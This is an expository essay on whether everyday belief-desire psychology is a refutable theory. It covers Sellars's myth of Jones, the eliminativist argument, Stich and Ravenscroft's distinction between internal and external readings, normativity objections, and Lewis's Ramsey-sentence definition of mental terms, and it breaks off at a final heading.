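# Is everyday talk of beliefs and desires a theory that could be refuted?

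## Explaining people by their beliefs and desires, and the claim that this could be mistaken

Folk psychology is the everyday practice of describing, explaining and predicting people by their mental states, such as beliefs, desires, hopes, fears and intentions. Philosophers also call it commonsense psychology or belief-desire psychology. Nearly everyone engages in it, mostly without noticing, and a range of moral, legal, educational and clinical practices seem to rest on it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) notes. The name does not settle whether the practice is a theory. Some philosophers think that it is, and that it could prove false, as older theories of fire and disease did. Eliminativists go further and hold that beliefs and desires do not exist.

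*What is Folk Psychology?* (Stich and Ravenscroft, 1993) gives an everyday example of explaining an action by beliefs and desires. Anna is looking through the peephole because she thinks that someone is knocking at the door. Most people would readily accept this explanation. It states her belief but not her desire, which is presumably to find out who is there. In another of the paper's examples, Henry VIII divorced Catherine of Aragon because he wanted a male heir. This explanation states the desire, and the listener fills in the belief that a new wife might give him one.

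We can also use Anna's beliefs and desires to predict what she will do. A friend sitting with her when the knock comes will expect her to get up, and will usually be right. The explanation still holds if Anna's belief is false. If the noise came from a loose shutter and the landing is empty, she still went to the peephole because she thought someone was there.

States of this kind are propositional attitudes, that is, mental states directed at a proposition, at something that can be true or false. Anna believes that someone is at the door. She could also hope it or fear it, and then the proposition would stay the same while the attitude changed. The content of a belief or desire is what it is about: what would make the belief true, or satisfy the desire. Anna's belief is true if there is somebody on the landing, and false if there is only a shutter. (Philosophers often call such states "intentional",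 which in this use means "about something" and has nothing to do with doing things on purpose.)

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism*, common sense treats beliefs as having content as well as causes and effects. Common-sense generalisations use both. For example, someone who wants something and believes that a certain action is the best way to get it will tend to perform that action unless something interferes. Anna looks through the peephole because she wants to know who is there and believes that looking is the best way to find out.

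A posit is an unobserved thing that a theory assumes to explain what people observe. Physicists posited molecules to explain how gases behave, and molecules turned out to exist. Chemists once posited phlogiston, a substance that burning things were supposed to give off, but it does not exist. Philosophers who call beliefs posits mean that we assume Anna has a belief to explain her walk to the door, roughly as physicists assumed molecules to explain the pressure of a gas. The idea seems odd at first. Stich and Ravenscroft concede that ordinary people do not think they are using a theory when they explain a neighbour's behaviour, and still less when they report their own thoughts.

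### Sellars's myth of Jones

Anna would protest that she may be wrong about the visitor, but surely not about *thinking* there is one. Many philosophers since Descartes would agree with her. Stich's example is his climb of Ayers Rock on his 42nd birthday. He might misremember the climb, but on the traditional view he cannot be mistaken when he sincerely says he believes he made it. If that is right, eliminativism is false, because people often make such statements and each one guarantees that at least one belief exists.

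In his 1956 essay *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*, the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars attacked this kind of certainty with a story, which he called both a myth and "anthropological science fiction".

The story begins in an imaginary prehistory, among people whose language describes only public things: objects in space, their properties, and what people say and do. Sellars calls the language Rylean, after Gilbert Ryle, who had argued that the idea of hidden mental episodes behind behaviour is a mistake. These people can discuss what would happen if things were different, and they can talk about speech itself, such as what a sentence means or whether it is true, but they have no word for a thought.

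Then a genius named Jones notices that his fellows act intelligently even when they aren't thinking out loud, and he wants to explain these silent cases. He theorizes that speech is the last stage of a process that begins with inner episodes, which he models on speech and treats as a kind of "inner speech". Sellars gives the example of a hungry person who says "Here is an edible object" and starts to eat. According to Jones, the true cause of the eating, given the hunger, is the inner utterance rather than the spoken one.

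Because speech is the model for the inner episodes, they have content, so a thought can be about food just as a sentence can. The model has limits, since no hidden tongue wags and inner speech makes no sound. Jones has no view about what the episodes consist of. Sellars allows that they might later turn out to be events in the brain, but that is not part of the theory. Thoughts are "in" people in the way that collisions of molecules are "in" a gas.

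In the last stage the ancestors apply the theory to themselves. At first they rely on behaviour: Tom watches Dick and concludes that Dick is thinking a certain thing, and Dick uses the same evidence to say so of himself. Jones then trains Dick to do without the evidence, applauding when Dick says "I am thinking that p" and his behaviour strongly supports it, and frowning when it does not. Dick eventually learns to report his thoughts directly and fairly reliably, and people begin to speak of each person's privileged access to his own mind. In Sellars's words, a language "with a purely theoretical use has gained a reporting role".

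Suppose Anna is one of Jones's pupils. She says "I think there's someone at the door" at once, without inference or doubt. Her report uses Jones's vocabulary, but it could still be wrong. Her training may misfire, so that she reports a thought she is not having, or Jones's whole theory may be bad. Stich and Ravenscroft press this second possibility, which Sellars did not stress. They suggest that Jones may have been less like Newton than like Velikovsky, who wrote a notorious catastrophist history of the planets. If later thinkers found a better explanation of behaviour that included nothing resembling inner speech, every sincere report of a thought might be false, including Anna's.

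There was no Jones, and there is no reason to suppose that anyone introduced talk of thoughts as an explicit theory. But the myth does not have to be history to count against the traditional view, which holds that a sincere report of one's own belief *cannot* be false. One coherent case, even an imaginary one, is enough to defeat that view if the people in it talk about their thoughts just as people now do, with the same assurance, and are mistaken. Tripodi's *Revisiting the Myth of Jones* accordingly restates the story as the conditional claim that if people with certain conceptual resources learned a certain theory and went through a certain training, they would acquire the concept of a thought. In Willem deVries's reconstruction, *Wilfrid Sellars's "Rylean Myth" or "Myth of Jones" Argument*, Sellars also needs only a coherent alternative to the traditional picture, in which people are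 either born with the concept of a thought or draw it directly from their own experience.

The myth removes the guarantee that people's reports are true, but it gives no reason to think that any of them are false. Sellars regarded the framework of thoughts as correct. He even warned that it would be "most misleading" to call concepts of thinking theoretical; he wanted only to use the contrast between theory and observation to clarify them. Eliminativists keep the comparison with theories but don't share his confidence that the framework is correct.

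Ausonio Marras argued that the story itself is incoherent, while Roderick Chisholm and Timm Triplett found it too implausible to deserve serious attention. The question is whether there could be people who discuss what their sentences mean yet have no notion of a thought. Incoherence would defeat the argument, since it depends on the story being possible. Implausibility would do less damage, but it would still weaken the argument somewhat, because deVries's version claims a degree of empirical plausibility for the story, not just logical possibility.

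Actual people also differ from Jones's pupils, who learned a theory that somebody could state. Stich and Ravenscroft remark that a neighbour asked to set out the theory of mind she taught her children will have no idea what the question means. The usual reply is that people can use a theory without being able to state it, much as speakers follow rules of grammar that they could not write down.

### The argument that there are no beliefs

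So folk psychology could be false, if it is a theory. Eliminativists claim that it *is* false, and conclude that there are no such things as beliefs. Stich and Ravenscroft find four claims in their writings:

1. "Belief", "desire" and similar words are theoretical terms of a commonsense theory of the mind.
2. That theory is seriously mistaken about the states and processes that give rise to behaviour.
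3. A mature science of the mind and brain will not refer to beliefs, desires and the rest.
4. Beliefs, desires and the rest do not exist.

Everyday talk of beliefs and desires can be a mistaken theory only if it is a theory, so much depends on how people actually understand one another. Showing that the theory is mistaken takes separate evidence, such as Paul Churchland's charge that it has stagnated and leaves dreams, memory and mental illness unexplained. Even if an eliminativist establishes both points, it does not follow that beliefs do not exist. Stich and Ravenscroft call the connections among the claims "murky" and see two routes to the conclusion. Some writers seem to infer directly from the theory's errors that the things it posits do not exist. It then follows almost immediately that a mature science will not include them, since such a science would not posit things that do not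 exist. Others seem to argue from the theory's errors that beliefs will be absent from mature science, and from that absence that they do not exist. Explicit arguments for this last step are hard to find.

The problem with the direct route is that people can be badly wrong about things that exist. Stich made this point against his own earlier arguments in *What Is a Theory of Mental Representation?* (1992). He says that common sense and cognitive science may well make incompatible claims about mental states, but that this does not show they are about different things. If it did, theorists could hardly ever disagree. And if every small correction to a theory meant that the things it posits did not exist, nothing that people now believe in would exist, because almost every current theory will be corrected in some way in the next century.

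The direct route therefore needs the further premise that the theoretical terms of a seriously mistaken theory refer to nothing, as Cohnitz (2007) explains in *What is Wrong with Arguments from Reference?* Stich had tacitly relied for this on David Lewis's account, on which a theoretical term refers to whatever comes close enough to playing the role that the theory describes, and to nothing if nothing comes close. William Lycan rejects the account. He expects "belief" to turn out to refer to some real, information-bearing inner state that people have so far described poorly, and he is willing to give up large parts of the common description without giving up beliefs. Stich objects that, by the same reasoning, one could say that phlogiston exists because it is oxygen, and that the early chemists were simply wrong about a lot of things.

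The longer argument, which goes through science, has a different gap. Botanists have no use for the category of weeds, because what counts as a weed depends on what people want in their gardens. Weeds still exist, and so do chairs and clothes. Phlogiston's absence from mature chemistry is evidence against it because the only reason anyone had to believe in it was to explain things like combustion. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether beliefs are more like phlogiston or weeds in this respect.

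### Light and demons

When scientists replace a theory, they may keep the things it posited or conclude that those things do not exist. Steven Savitt drew this distinction in 1974. In conservative theory change, the new theory keeps the old theory's posits, often in revised form. The standard example is light. Physicists came to understand light as electromagnetic radiation and dropped or corrected much of what people had thought about it, but no one concluded that light does not exist.

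In radical theory change, people stop believing in the entities that the old theory posited. For example, people once explained bizarre behaviour by demonic possession. Modern accounts of schizophrenia or Tourette's syndrome contain nothing that anyone could sensibly identify with a malevolent spirit, so people concluded that demons do not exist, rather than that demons are a disorder of the brain.

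Eliminativists predict that science will show that beliefs don't exist, just as demons don't. Suppose scientists one day have a full account of what happened in Anna's head when she heard the knock. They might find a state that was caused by the noise, carried the information that someone was outside, and sent her to the peephole. On this conservative outcome, Anna had a belief, even if the state was unlike a sentence and had other features that people didn't expect beliefs to have. On the radical outcome, scientists find no state that was both about a visitor and made her legs move. "Because she thinks that someone is at the door" would then be a false explanation of why she went to the peephole, in the same way that "because a demon drove her" is false.

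Discovering that Anna's belief is a state of her brain would not by itself support eliminativism. Some early eliminativists were inclined to say both that there are no mental states, only brain states, and that mental states are real but are nothing more than brain states. William Lycan and George Pappas argued in 1972 that these claims are incompatible, since a thing that is identical with a brain state exists. There are also many possible outcomes between reduction, as happened with light, and elimination, as happened with demons. Even writers with eliminativist sympathies grant that scientists often rework a flawed theory heavily, keeping some posits and dropping others, and folk psychology could be revised in the same way.

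### Three accounts of the practice

Philosophers disagree about what Anna's friend is doing when he explains her behaviour. According to theory-theory, people understand minds by applying a body of generalisations about mental states, usually without being aware of it. According to simulation theory, they understand others by running their own mental processes on pretend inputs. The friend imagines thinking that someone is at the door and finds out what he would then do. According to Daniel Hutto's narrative practice hypothesis, children learn to explain actions by reasons through shared stories about people who act for reasons. Theory-theory directly implies the eliminativist's first claim, that everyday talk of beliefs and desires is a theory. The other two accounts do not, but whether this weakens the case for eliminating beliefs is a separate question.

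The answer matters outside the philosophy of mind, and Jerry Fodor and others thought the collapse of commonsense psychology would be a catastrophe. A patient consents to an operation only if she understands what the surgeon will do and is willing to go through with it, and an honest person does not assert what he believes to be false. If there are no beliefs or desires, nobody has ever consented to anything or told a lie, unless someone can restate these standards in other terms.

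## In what senses the practice might be a theory

The eliminativist's first claim is that "belief" and "desire" are terms of a commonsense theory of the mind. Stich and Ravenscroft observe that writers on both sides tend to treat this claim as clear, although they mean quite different things by it. In some senses of "folk psychology", the term refers to a set of statements about the mind, which could be false. In other senses, folk psychology contains no statements, so, like a knitting pattern, it could not be shown to be a false theory.

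### Five abilities

Stich and Ravenscroft list five abilities of normal adults that a theory of mind might explain. These include describing people, explaining what they do, and predicting what they will do. People say that Columbus believed the earth was round, and they explain why Henry VIII wanted a divorce. Almost everyone expects a motorist approaching a red light to stop, and she usually does. Predictions are more impressive than explanations in one respect, because they can often be checked independently. People could all agree about why Henry wanted a divorce and be wrong, but they will soon see whether the motorist stops.

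People can also anticipate behaviour without saying anything. When an umpire throws a star player out of a baseball game, the spectators immediately look at the hot-tempered manager, and the umpire may already be backing away. Similarly, a cat anticipates which way a mouse will run, presumably without saying anything to itself.

Finally, people recognise generalisations about the mind when they hear them. For example, someone who watches a traffic light turn from red to green usually comes to believe that it has turned. Someone who believes that all scorpions are poisonous, and comes to believe that Henry's pet is a scorpion, will typically come to believe that the pet is poisonous. Someone at a bar who wants to order a beer and has no stronger conflicting desire will typically order one. Most people immediately agree with all of these. This is the only one of the five abilities that openly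 involves anything like the principles of a theory.

The list is incomplete and has no obvious stopping point. If one tightly integrated mechanism produces all five abilities, we could define folk psychology as whatever that mechanism does. But different mechanisms might produce different abilities, in which case, as Stich and Ravenscroft concede, we could only stipulate which ones count. *The functions of folk psychology* also questions two assumptions philosophers have made throughout the debate, that the practice consists of predicting and explaining behaviour and that one mechanism does both. If the second assumption is wrong, people might use something like a theory when they reason about Henry's scorpion but not when they glance at the manager.

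### Inside or outside the head

Generalisations like the one about the scorpion are platitudes, meaning that nearly everyone accepts them and knows that others do too. David Lewis used the platitudes to define words such as "belief", and treated the whole collection as a theory. One could also reserve the name "folk psychology" for a shorter, more abstract theory from which the platitudes follow. Stich and Ravenscroft call both readings external, since neither implies anything about what is in people's heads. On the internal reading, "folk psychology" refers to whatever mechanism in the head lets people describe, explain and predict behaviour.

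Linguists face a similar choice about grammar. English speakers can tell at once that "the cat sat on the mat" is a proper sentence and that "cat the on mat sat the" is not, and a linguist can write down rules that yield these judgements. Some theorists, including Stich in 1972, have asked only that a grammar capture the judgements in a simple way. Noam Chomsky and Jerry Fodor thought that a correct grammar should also state the rules that speakers have in their heads and use when they talk. A set of rules could meet the first standard perfectly and still have nothing to do with how anyone produces a sentence.

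Psychologists' preferred phrase, "theory of mind", has much the same ambiguity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they use it both for the ability to read minds and for the theory that is supposed to explain that ability. So a psychologist who reports that four-year-olds "have a theory of mind" may mean only that the children have the ability.

The two readings would coincide if the mechanism in the head stored exactly the platitudes and nothing else. Stich and Ravenscroft think this unlikely for two reasons. First, anyone who accepts the platitude about scorpions will accept the same thing about snakes, mushrooms and endlessly many other things, and it seems absurd to suppose that people store each one separately. Second, to explain how a spectator gets from an umpire's gesture to an expectation about the manager, psychologists would almost certainly need principles that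 the spectator could neither state nor recognise. Similarly, if Chomsky is even roughly right about language, most people would need a crash course in linguistics before they could understand a statement of the grammar they already use.

An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry suggests that the platitudes express only the part of the internal theory that people can consciously access, so everyday talk is a rough guide to the rest. It gives an example from work that Barbara Von Eckardt discusses. People tend to assume that baby-faced adults are physically weak, low in status and not very clever. Few would offer this as something that everybody knows, so it belongs to folk psychology on the internal reading but hardly on the external one. There is no reason to think that baby-faced people are less clever, but correcting that assumption would cast no doubt on the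 existence of beliefs.

The same entry points out that people may carry no theory of the mind in their heads. If so, at least the internal version of theory-theory is wrong, and eliminativists who adopt that version would have no stored theory to refute.

### The little man and his books

Stich and Ravenscroft explain what a theory in the head might be by borrowing Fodor's whimsical 1968 account of how people tie their shoes. In it, a little man lives in the head and keeps a library. When someone intends to tie her shoes, he takes down a volume called *Tying One's Shoes* and reads the first instruction, which is to take the left free end of the shoelace in the left hand. He presses the button with those words on it, and machinery moves the hand. He does the same for each instruction until he comes to the word "end", and then he puts the book back.

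The obvious objection is that a little man who can read and follow instructions needs explaining as much as the person does. Fodor answers by replacing him with a staff of less capable little men. A foreman is in charge of grasping shoelaces, and the workers under him only look for laces or bend fingers. The replacements continue until every job is simple enough for the nervous system to do without instructions, so no little men are left to explain.

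On this picture, a person can use a book without knowing what is in it, just as the neighbour uses a theory of mind that she could not set out. Philosophers call principles that people use without being able to state them "tacit".

The shoe-tying book contains only instructions. Stich and Ravenscroft suggest that for some abilities the little man may need two books, one of statements and one of rules for using them. In physics, the first might contain the laws of mechanics and the second might explain how to solve problems with them. Only the laws can be true or false, because the rules are instructions, which may work well or badly but contain no claims. Someone could call a book of rules a "theory", but it would make no obvious sense to say that this theory is false.

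Suppose that the friend sitting with Anna believes that people who want to know something, and think that looking will tell them, usually look. He also has rules for applying such generalizations to particular people, and he works out that Anna will go to the peephole. Another friend has only the rule "If she wants to know who is there and thinks that looking will tell her, expect her to look." The two friends will always make the same predictions, but only the first believes a generalization that could be false.

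It may be hard to tell whether a real brain represents a rule or only behaves in accordance with it. For example, a device that produces "x" whenever someone feeds it "x and y" follows a rule of logic, but it is not clear whether it contains a representation of that rule. The philosopher Gareth Evans suggested that it does only if the same mechanism is at work every time it moves from "x and y" to "x". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that this standard causes trouble when philosophers apply it to the ability to read minds. Until there is an agreed standard, two scientists could know everything about how Anna's friend makes his predictions and still disagree about which rules his brain represents.

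### What is left to be false

If people store statements about beliefs and desires, the eliminativist's second claim, that folk psychology is a seriously mistaken theory, at least makes sense, because the statements could be false even if the rules for using them could not. But Stich and Ravenscroft regard it as a real possibility that people have only rules. In that case, they conclude, the second claim cannot be correct, because folk psychology on the internal reading would contain no claims. Whether an eliminativist who adopts the internal reading can be right therefore depends on the outcome of unfinished research.

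Stich and Ravenscroft add in a footnote that rules may presuppose things that are false. Suppose an old medical handbook says, "Find out which demon has entered the patient and call it by name." The instruction is neither true nor false, but nobody can carry it out if there are no demons. Similarly, the second friend's rule starts from what Anna wants and thinks, so it never applies if people have no wants or thoughts, however useful it may seem to him. Stich and Ravenscroft say that the notion of presupposition needs a good deal of clarification, but they allow that the eliminativist might target what the rules presuppose. This concession is larger than its place in a footnote suggests, because an eliminativist mainly wants to show that beliefs do not exist, and a practice made up entirely of rules could take their existence for granted just as a theory could.

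The little man's books are written in sentences, but the brain may store what it knows in some other way. A connectionist network, for instance, consists of many simple units joined by connections of different strengths, and what it has learned is spread over those strengths. A mental model, in the sense popularized by the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird, is closer to a map or a scale model, with parts that stand for parts of a situation. Some networks and models translate easily into a list of statements, but others may have no single well-motivated translation. Stich and Ravenscroft hold that if a network or model without such a translation underlies people's everyday predictions, it makes no obvious sense to call folk psychology true or false.

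The table sets out the six possibilities that they distinguish.

| Reading | What folk psychology would be | Could it be false? |
|---|---|---|
| External | The platitudes | Yes |
| External | A theory that systematises the platitudes | Yes, but there may be several such theories |
| Internal | Statements together with rules for using them | The statements could |
| Internal | A network or mental model that translates into statements in one well-motivated way | Yes |
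| Internal | Rules only | No, but the rules may presuppose something false |
| Internal | A network or mental model with no such translation | No |

The last "no" is open to question. A sea chart does not translate into one privileged list of sentences either, but it is wrong if it shows an island where there is only water. Some theory-theorists, including Heidi Maibom and Peter Godfrey-Smith, think folk psychology is a model rather than a set of laws. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Godfrey-Smith thinks such a model is useful because its structure resembles that of what it models. If some part of the model stands for beliefs and nothing in people corresponds to it, that resemblance fails, and the eliminativist has something to attack after all. Stich and Ravenscroft's conclusion seems safer for a network in which no part stands for a belief.

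On the external reading there is always something that could be false, since platitudes are statements, but there may be too many candidates for the theory. Linguists know that several quite different grammars can yield the same judgements about sentences and be about equally simple, and the same could happen with the platitudes. One theory might say that each belief is a separate inner state that can cause actions by itself. Another might say that to have a belief is to have a broad tendency to act and reason in certain ways. Suppose that both yield the platitudes about traffic lights, scorpions and beer. If neuroscientists found no separate inner states of the right kind, they would refute the first theory but not the second. Stich and Ravenscroft conclude that the eliminativist has "no determinate target" unless there is some reason to say that one of them is *the* theory in everyday talk.

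An eliminativist could reply by attacking the platitudes themselves, which every systematisation has to include. If nobody has ever believed anything, then nobody has come to believe that a traffic light changed, and the platitude about traffic lights is false on any systematisation. But the eliminativist then needs evidence that there are no beliefs, and the usual evidence is that some deeper assumption about them, such as that they are separate inner states, has turned out to be wrong. The systematisations may disagree about exactly those assumptions.

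Stich and Ravenscroft mention another drawback, which is that the external theory may have nothing to do with how people actually explain and predict one another's behavior. Refuting it might then be like refuting a grammarian's rule that no speaker has ever followed.

### Warning, promising and praising

Some philosophers object to calling the practice a theory. Stich and Ravenscroft report that Kathleen Wilkes and R. A. Sharpe were among those who held that its basic function is not to predict and explain behaviour. People use talk of beliefs and desires to warn, promise, congratulate, and do many other things that keep their dealings running smoothly. The objection is in the spirit of Wittgenstein's later work, which drew attention to the many things people do with words.

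Much of this is plainly true. When Anna tells a friend "I intend to pay you back on Friday", she is giving her word, and he may hold her to it. She is not proposing a hypothesis about the causes of her future behaviour.

Eliminativists mostly accept this and deny that it matters. Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, grants that people rely mainly on folk psychology in dealing with one another. He thinks this makes it hard to give up but is no reason to think it true, and that something else could take over any of its functions. He and other eliminativists say that people also use folk psychology to state what causes behaviour, and that those statements can be false.

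The reply works well against the simple form of the objection, because many of the other uses depend on statements. If someone warns Anna that her landlord thinks she has moved out, the warning is mistaken unless the landlord does think so. Even the promise depends on Anna's state of mind, since it is insincere if she doesn't intend to pay. These examples show that a remark can be a warning or a promise and still depend on whether somebody has a certain belief or intention, though they don't show that beliefs and intentions exist.

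Victoria McGeer and Tadeusz Zawidzki have defended a more ambitious version of the idea. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes their view, people use folk psychology mainly to shape minds rather than to read them. Through imitation, teaching and pressure to conform, people learn to behave as others expect of someone with the beliefs and desires they profess. A father who tells his son "You don't really want to hit your sister" may be trying to make it true. On this view, people become easier to predict because they have shaped one another in this way, and theorising about minds is a late and marginal skill.

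This view would weaken the idea that folk psychology is first of all a theory, but it protects beliefs less than one might expect. People often defend folk psychology by pointing out that its predictions usually come true. If training explains much of that success, the success is weaker evidence that people have correctly identified the inner causes of behaviour. On this view, people also still predict and explain one another's behaviour by saying what others believe and want, and those statements could be false.

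### Norms of rationality

Another objection is that the platitudes may be norms of rational thought, or truths that follow from what "belief" and "desire" mean, rather than empirical generalisations that observation could overturn. If they are norms, the platitude about the scorpion is roughly a claim about what a person *ought* to conclude. If they are true by meaning, it is more like "bachelors are unmarried".

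Donald Davidson is the best-known source of the first idea. On his view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, people ascribe beliefs and desires by methods that are inseparable from norms of rationality. They use a principle of charity, interpreting a person so that most of what she thinks and does comes out as reasonable. Suppose that Anna says that all scorpions are poisonous and that Henry's pet is a scorpion, and then lets it walk over her hand because, she says, it is harmless. Her friend will suppose that she is joking, has changed her mind, or does not know what "poisonous" means. If nothing she said or did ever made sense, he would stop crediting her with beliefs at all. In neither case would he think that a law of psychology had been refuted.

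Churchland answers a related argument, which he finds in Daniel Dennett, Karl Popper and Joseph Margolis, that the generalisations of folk psychology are norms. One such generalisation is that anyone who believes that *p*, and believes that if *p* then *q*, will believe that *q*, barring confusion, distraction and the like. This may seem to be a norm because it relies on a logical relation between propositions. Churchland compares it to the gas law, which states that a gas with pressure *P*, volume *V* and quantity *μ* has the temperature *PV/μR*, where *R* is a constant, barring very high pressure or density. That law relies on arithmetical relations between numbers, yet nobody takes it for a norm. In his view, people read a norm into the psychological law only because they value the pattern it describes. Folk psychology also describes patterns that people do not value. For example, someone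 who wants a thing with all his heart and learns that it will not happen is shattered, unless he has unusual strength of character, but few would say that he ought to be.

Churchland also argues that the laws of folk psychology ascribe only minimal rationality to people, well short of any ideal. So we cannot explain all of the laws' failures by saying that people fall short of a sound standard.

The comparison with gases shows that a law can involve logical relations without being a norm, but it doesn't fully answer Davidson, whose point is about how anyone finds out what a person believes. Physicists can measure the temperature of a gas with a mercury thermometer, without using the gas law, so they can discover that a gas departs from the law. If people can identify Anna's beliefs only by assuming that she is mostly rational, they have no independent way to discover that she is mostly irrational.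 They can still catch her in particular mistakes, but only while assuming that most of her other beliefs make sense.

If the objection is right and the platitudes are norms or conceptual truths, no experiment could show that they are false, and the eliminativist would have to give up his second claim as it stands. But it would not follow that there are beliefs. "A witch is a woman with magical powers" may be true by definition, but there are no witches. The rules of chess cannot be false either, but it can be false that two people are playing chess. Similarly, "Anna believes that someone is at the door" would be false if Anna did not meet the conditions for having that belief.

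How secure beliefs would be then depends on those conditions. If a person has beliefs whenever we can make good sense of what she says and does, Anna clearly has them, and it is hard to see what a neuroscientist could find in her head to show otherwise. But if the conditions also require inner states that cause her behaviour, she might fail to meet them even though everything she does looks reasonable. Churchland, who denies that the laws of folk psychology are true by definition, thinks such causes are part of what people mean by "belief".

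The same norms can also help the eliminativist. According to the encyclopedia, some philosophers argue that principles of charity could have no place in a mature science of the mind, and that folk psychology works only for creatures whom people can interpret as reasoning much as they do. Stich suggested in 1983 that folk psychology is unfit to explain the behaviour of very young children and animals. If these philosophers are right, the norms that were supposed to protect beliefs from elimination instead support the eliminativist's third claim, that mature science will not mention beliefs. He would still need to show that beliefs, like phlogiston, do not exist, because science can also leave out things that do exist, such as weeds.

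## Theory-theory: beliefs and desires as posited inner causes

According to theory-theory, Anna's friend infers that a belief and a desire are the inner causes of Anna's walk to the peephole. David Lewis's *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970) gives a general account of what the new words in a theory mean, and his *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972) applies it to words for mental states. His definition makes it fairly clear what the world would have to be like for beliefs and desires not to exist.

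### Lewis's definition

Lewis introduces the method with a detective who explains the murder of Mr Body to everyone gathered in a country house. X, Y and Z conspired to kill him, the detective says. Y set a time bomb in the attic, X later met Z in the billiard room and gave him the lead pipe, and so on. The listeners have never heard of X, Y or Z, and the detective does not define the names. X is whoever did what he says X did. If the listeners learn that Plum, Peacock and Mustard did what he says X, Y and Z did, and that no other three people did, they have to conclude that X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard.

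Lewis treats "belief" and "desire" like the detective's names. The method has five steps:

1. Collect the platitudes about how mental states, sensations and behaviour cause one another.
2. Join them into one long sentence. It contains mental terms, such as "belief", and other terms that people can understand without them, such as "water" and "causes".
3. Replace each mental term with a variable, using the same variable wherever the term occurs.
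4. Put "There are states *x*, *y* and so on, such that" in front. Philosophers call the result a Ramsey sentence, after F. P. Ramsey.
5. Define each mental term as the name of the state that fills its place.

If there are only two mental terms, we can write the long sentence as T[*b*, *d*], where *b* stands for belief and *d* for desire. The Ramsey sentence is then ∃*x*∃*y* T[*x*, *y*], which means that some pair of states satisfies the platitudes about belief and desire. Belief is the first member of the one pair that satisfies T[*x*, *y*], and desire is the second. Although beliefs and desires affect each other, the definition is not circular, because it picks out both states at once.

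Lewis treats belief as a single state that relates people to propositions, much as temperature in centigrade relates objects to numbers. He therefore does not need a separate term for each thing a person might believe.

If no pair satisfies the sentence, "belief" names nothing, though it still has a meaning, as "Santa Claus" does. Lewis thinks "belief" would also name nothing if two pairs satisfied the sentence, as "the moon of Mars" names nothing because Mars has two moons.

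The definition also leaves open what beliefs are made of. If neuroscientists find that a certain brain state fills the role of belief, it follows that belief is that brain state, just as it followed that X was Plum. This would be the conservative outcome, as with light.

### Ten platitudes and two unknown states

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the method with three platitudes about pain. A slightly larger example, with ten platitudes about belief and desire, also shows how the theory could fail:

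1. Someone who sees or hears that something is so usually comes to believe it.
2. Someone who believes something usually still believes it an hour later, unless she has seen or heard otherwise.
3. Someone who believes one thing, and believes that a second follows from it, tends to believe the second.
4. Someone who believes something usually says so if asked.
5. Someone who has had no water all day wants some.
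6. Someone who wants something, and believes that an action will get it, tends to perform that action.
7. Someone who wants something, and believes that she needs something else to get it, tends to want that too.
8. Someone who wants something usually stops wanting it once she believes that she has it.
9. Someone who wants something, and comes to believe that she will never get it, tends to look downcast.
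10. Someone asked why she did something usually names the belief and the desire that made her do it.

After the third step, the platitude about action reads: "Someone who is in state *y* towards something, and in state *x* towards the proposition that an action will get it, tends to perform that action."

Requiring a pair of states to satisfy all ten platitudes would be too strict. If the detective should have said 11:37 rather than 11:17, nobody did everything in his story, but his listeners would still say that X was Plum. Lewis therefore lets a theory's terms name whatever comes nearest to fitting the theory, provided it comes near enough and nothing else comes equally near. He builds this tolerance into the theory made up of the platitudes. He forms every combination that contains most of them, joins the platitudes within each combination with "and", and joins the combinations with "or".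 If "most" means at least six out of ten, there are 386 such combinations, and a pair of states has to satisfy only one of them.

In one possible world, neuroscientists find two kinds of brain state, K and L. When Anna hears a knock, she enters state K towards the proposition that someone is at the door. The state lasts, and together with an L state it causes her to go to the peephole. K and L satisfy nine of the ten platitudes, and no other pair satisfies nearly as many. They fail the last one because people explaining their own actions often name K and L states that played no part in those actions. According to Lewis's definition, K is belief and L is desire. People in this world therefore have beliefs and desires but are worse at identifying their own reasons than they thought.

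In another world, people behave in the same way, but hundreds of separate systems produce their behaviour. One system takes people to the door after a knock, and another produces the words "someone's there". The nearest thing to a belief is M, a state that people enter when they see or hear something, but it fades within a second and affects only the size of their pupils. The nearest thing to a desire is N, which occurs in people who have had no water all day and only speeds up their pulse. M and N satisfy the platitudes about perception and water but none of the other eight. By Lewis's definition, nobody in this world has ever believed or wanted anything, and "she went because she thought someone was there" is false of everyone. The example only has to show what the definition implies, though it is hard to see how such systems could produce anything as flexible as human behaviour.

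So Lewis's tolerance for near-fits still allows the theory to be false, but it makes refutation a matter of degree. If the best pair satisfied five or six platitudes, two people could agree about every fact of neuroscience and still disagree about whether beliefs exist. Lewis says that near-fits are hard to analyse but easy to understand, which is true of the two worlds above but not of the cases between them.

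The result also depends on choices that the method leaves open. Counting gives every platitude the same weight, but many people would say that a state that never influenced action could not be a desire, however well it fitted the other platitudes. Lewis considers making some platitudes compulsory, which would allow for this. Another choice is what counts as a state. A defender of belief might say that the hundreds of systems in the second world together fill the role of belief. Lewis's definition does not clearly exclude this, since it allows states "of whatever sort". Philosophers with other theories of reference would not use fit with the platitudes to decide the question at all.

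Psychologists also correct folk psychology, so it is unclear which version of it defines "belief". People in the first world might drop the platitude about naming one's own reasons. Lewis considers two answers without choosing between them. One is that the current version of a theory defines its terms, in which case their meanings keep changing without anyone noticing. The other is that the original version defines them, so their meanings stay the same, but we may have to look at history to find them. The second answer is particularly awkward for folk psychology, because nobody introduced it and there is no original version to look up.

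In Lewis's full theory, which also covers sensations, the mental terms "stand or fall together", so if commonsense psychology failed badly enough, neither beliefs nor pains would exist. An eliminativist who denies that beliefs exist but accepts that pains do would need to define pain separately, without mentioning beliefs.

Lewis did not expect the theory to fail. In a passage quoted by the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2024), he lists several absurd conclusions, including that it is "a wide-open scientific question whether anyone has ever believed anything". He says that an argument for any of them is much more likely to contain a mistake than to prove its conclusion. This is consistent with his definition, which only specifies what would count as failure. His point is a good reason to distrust a clever philosophical proof that there are no beliefs, but a weaker reason to dismiss a discovery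 about the brain like the one in the second world.

### Whether the platitudes are everyone's

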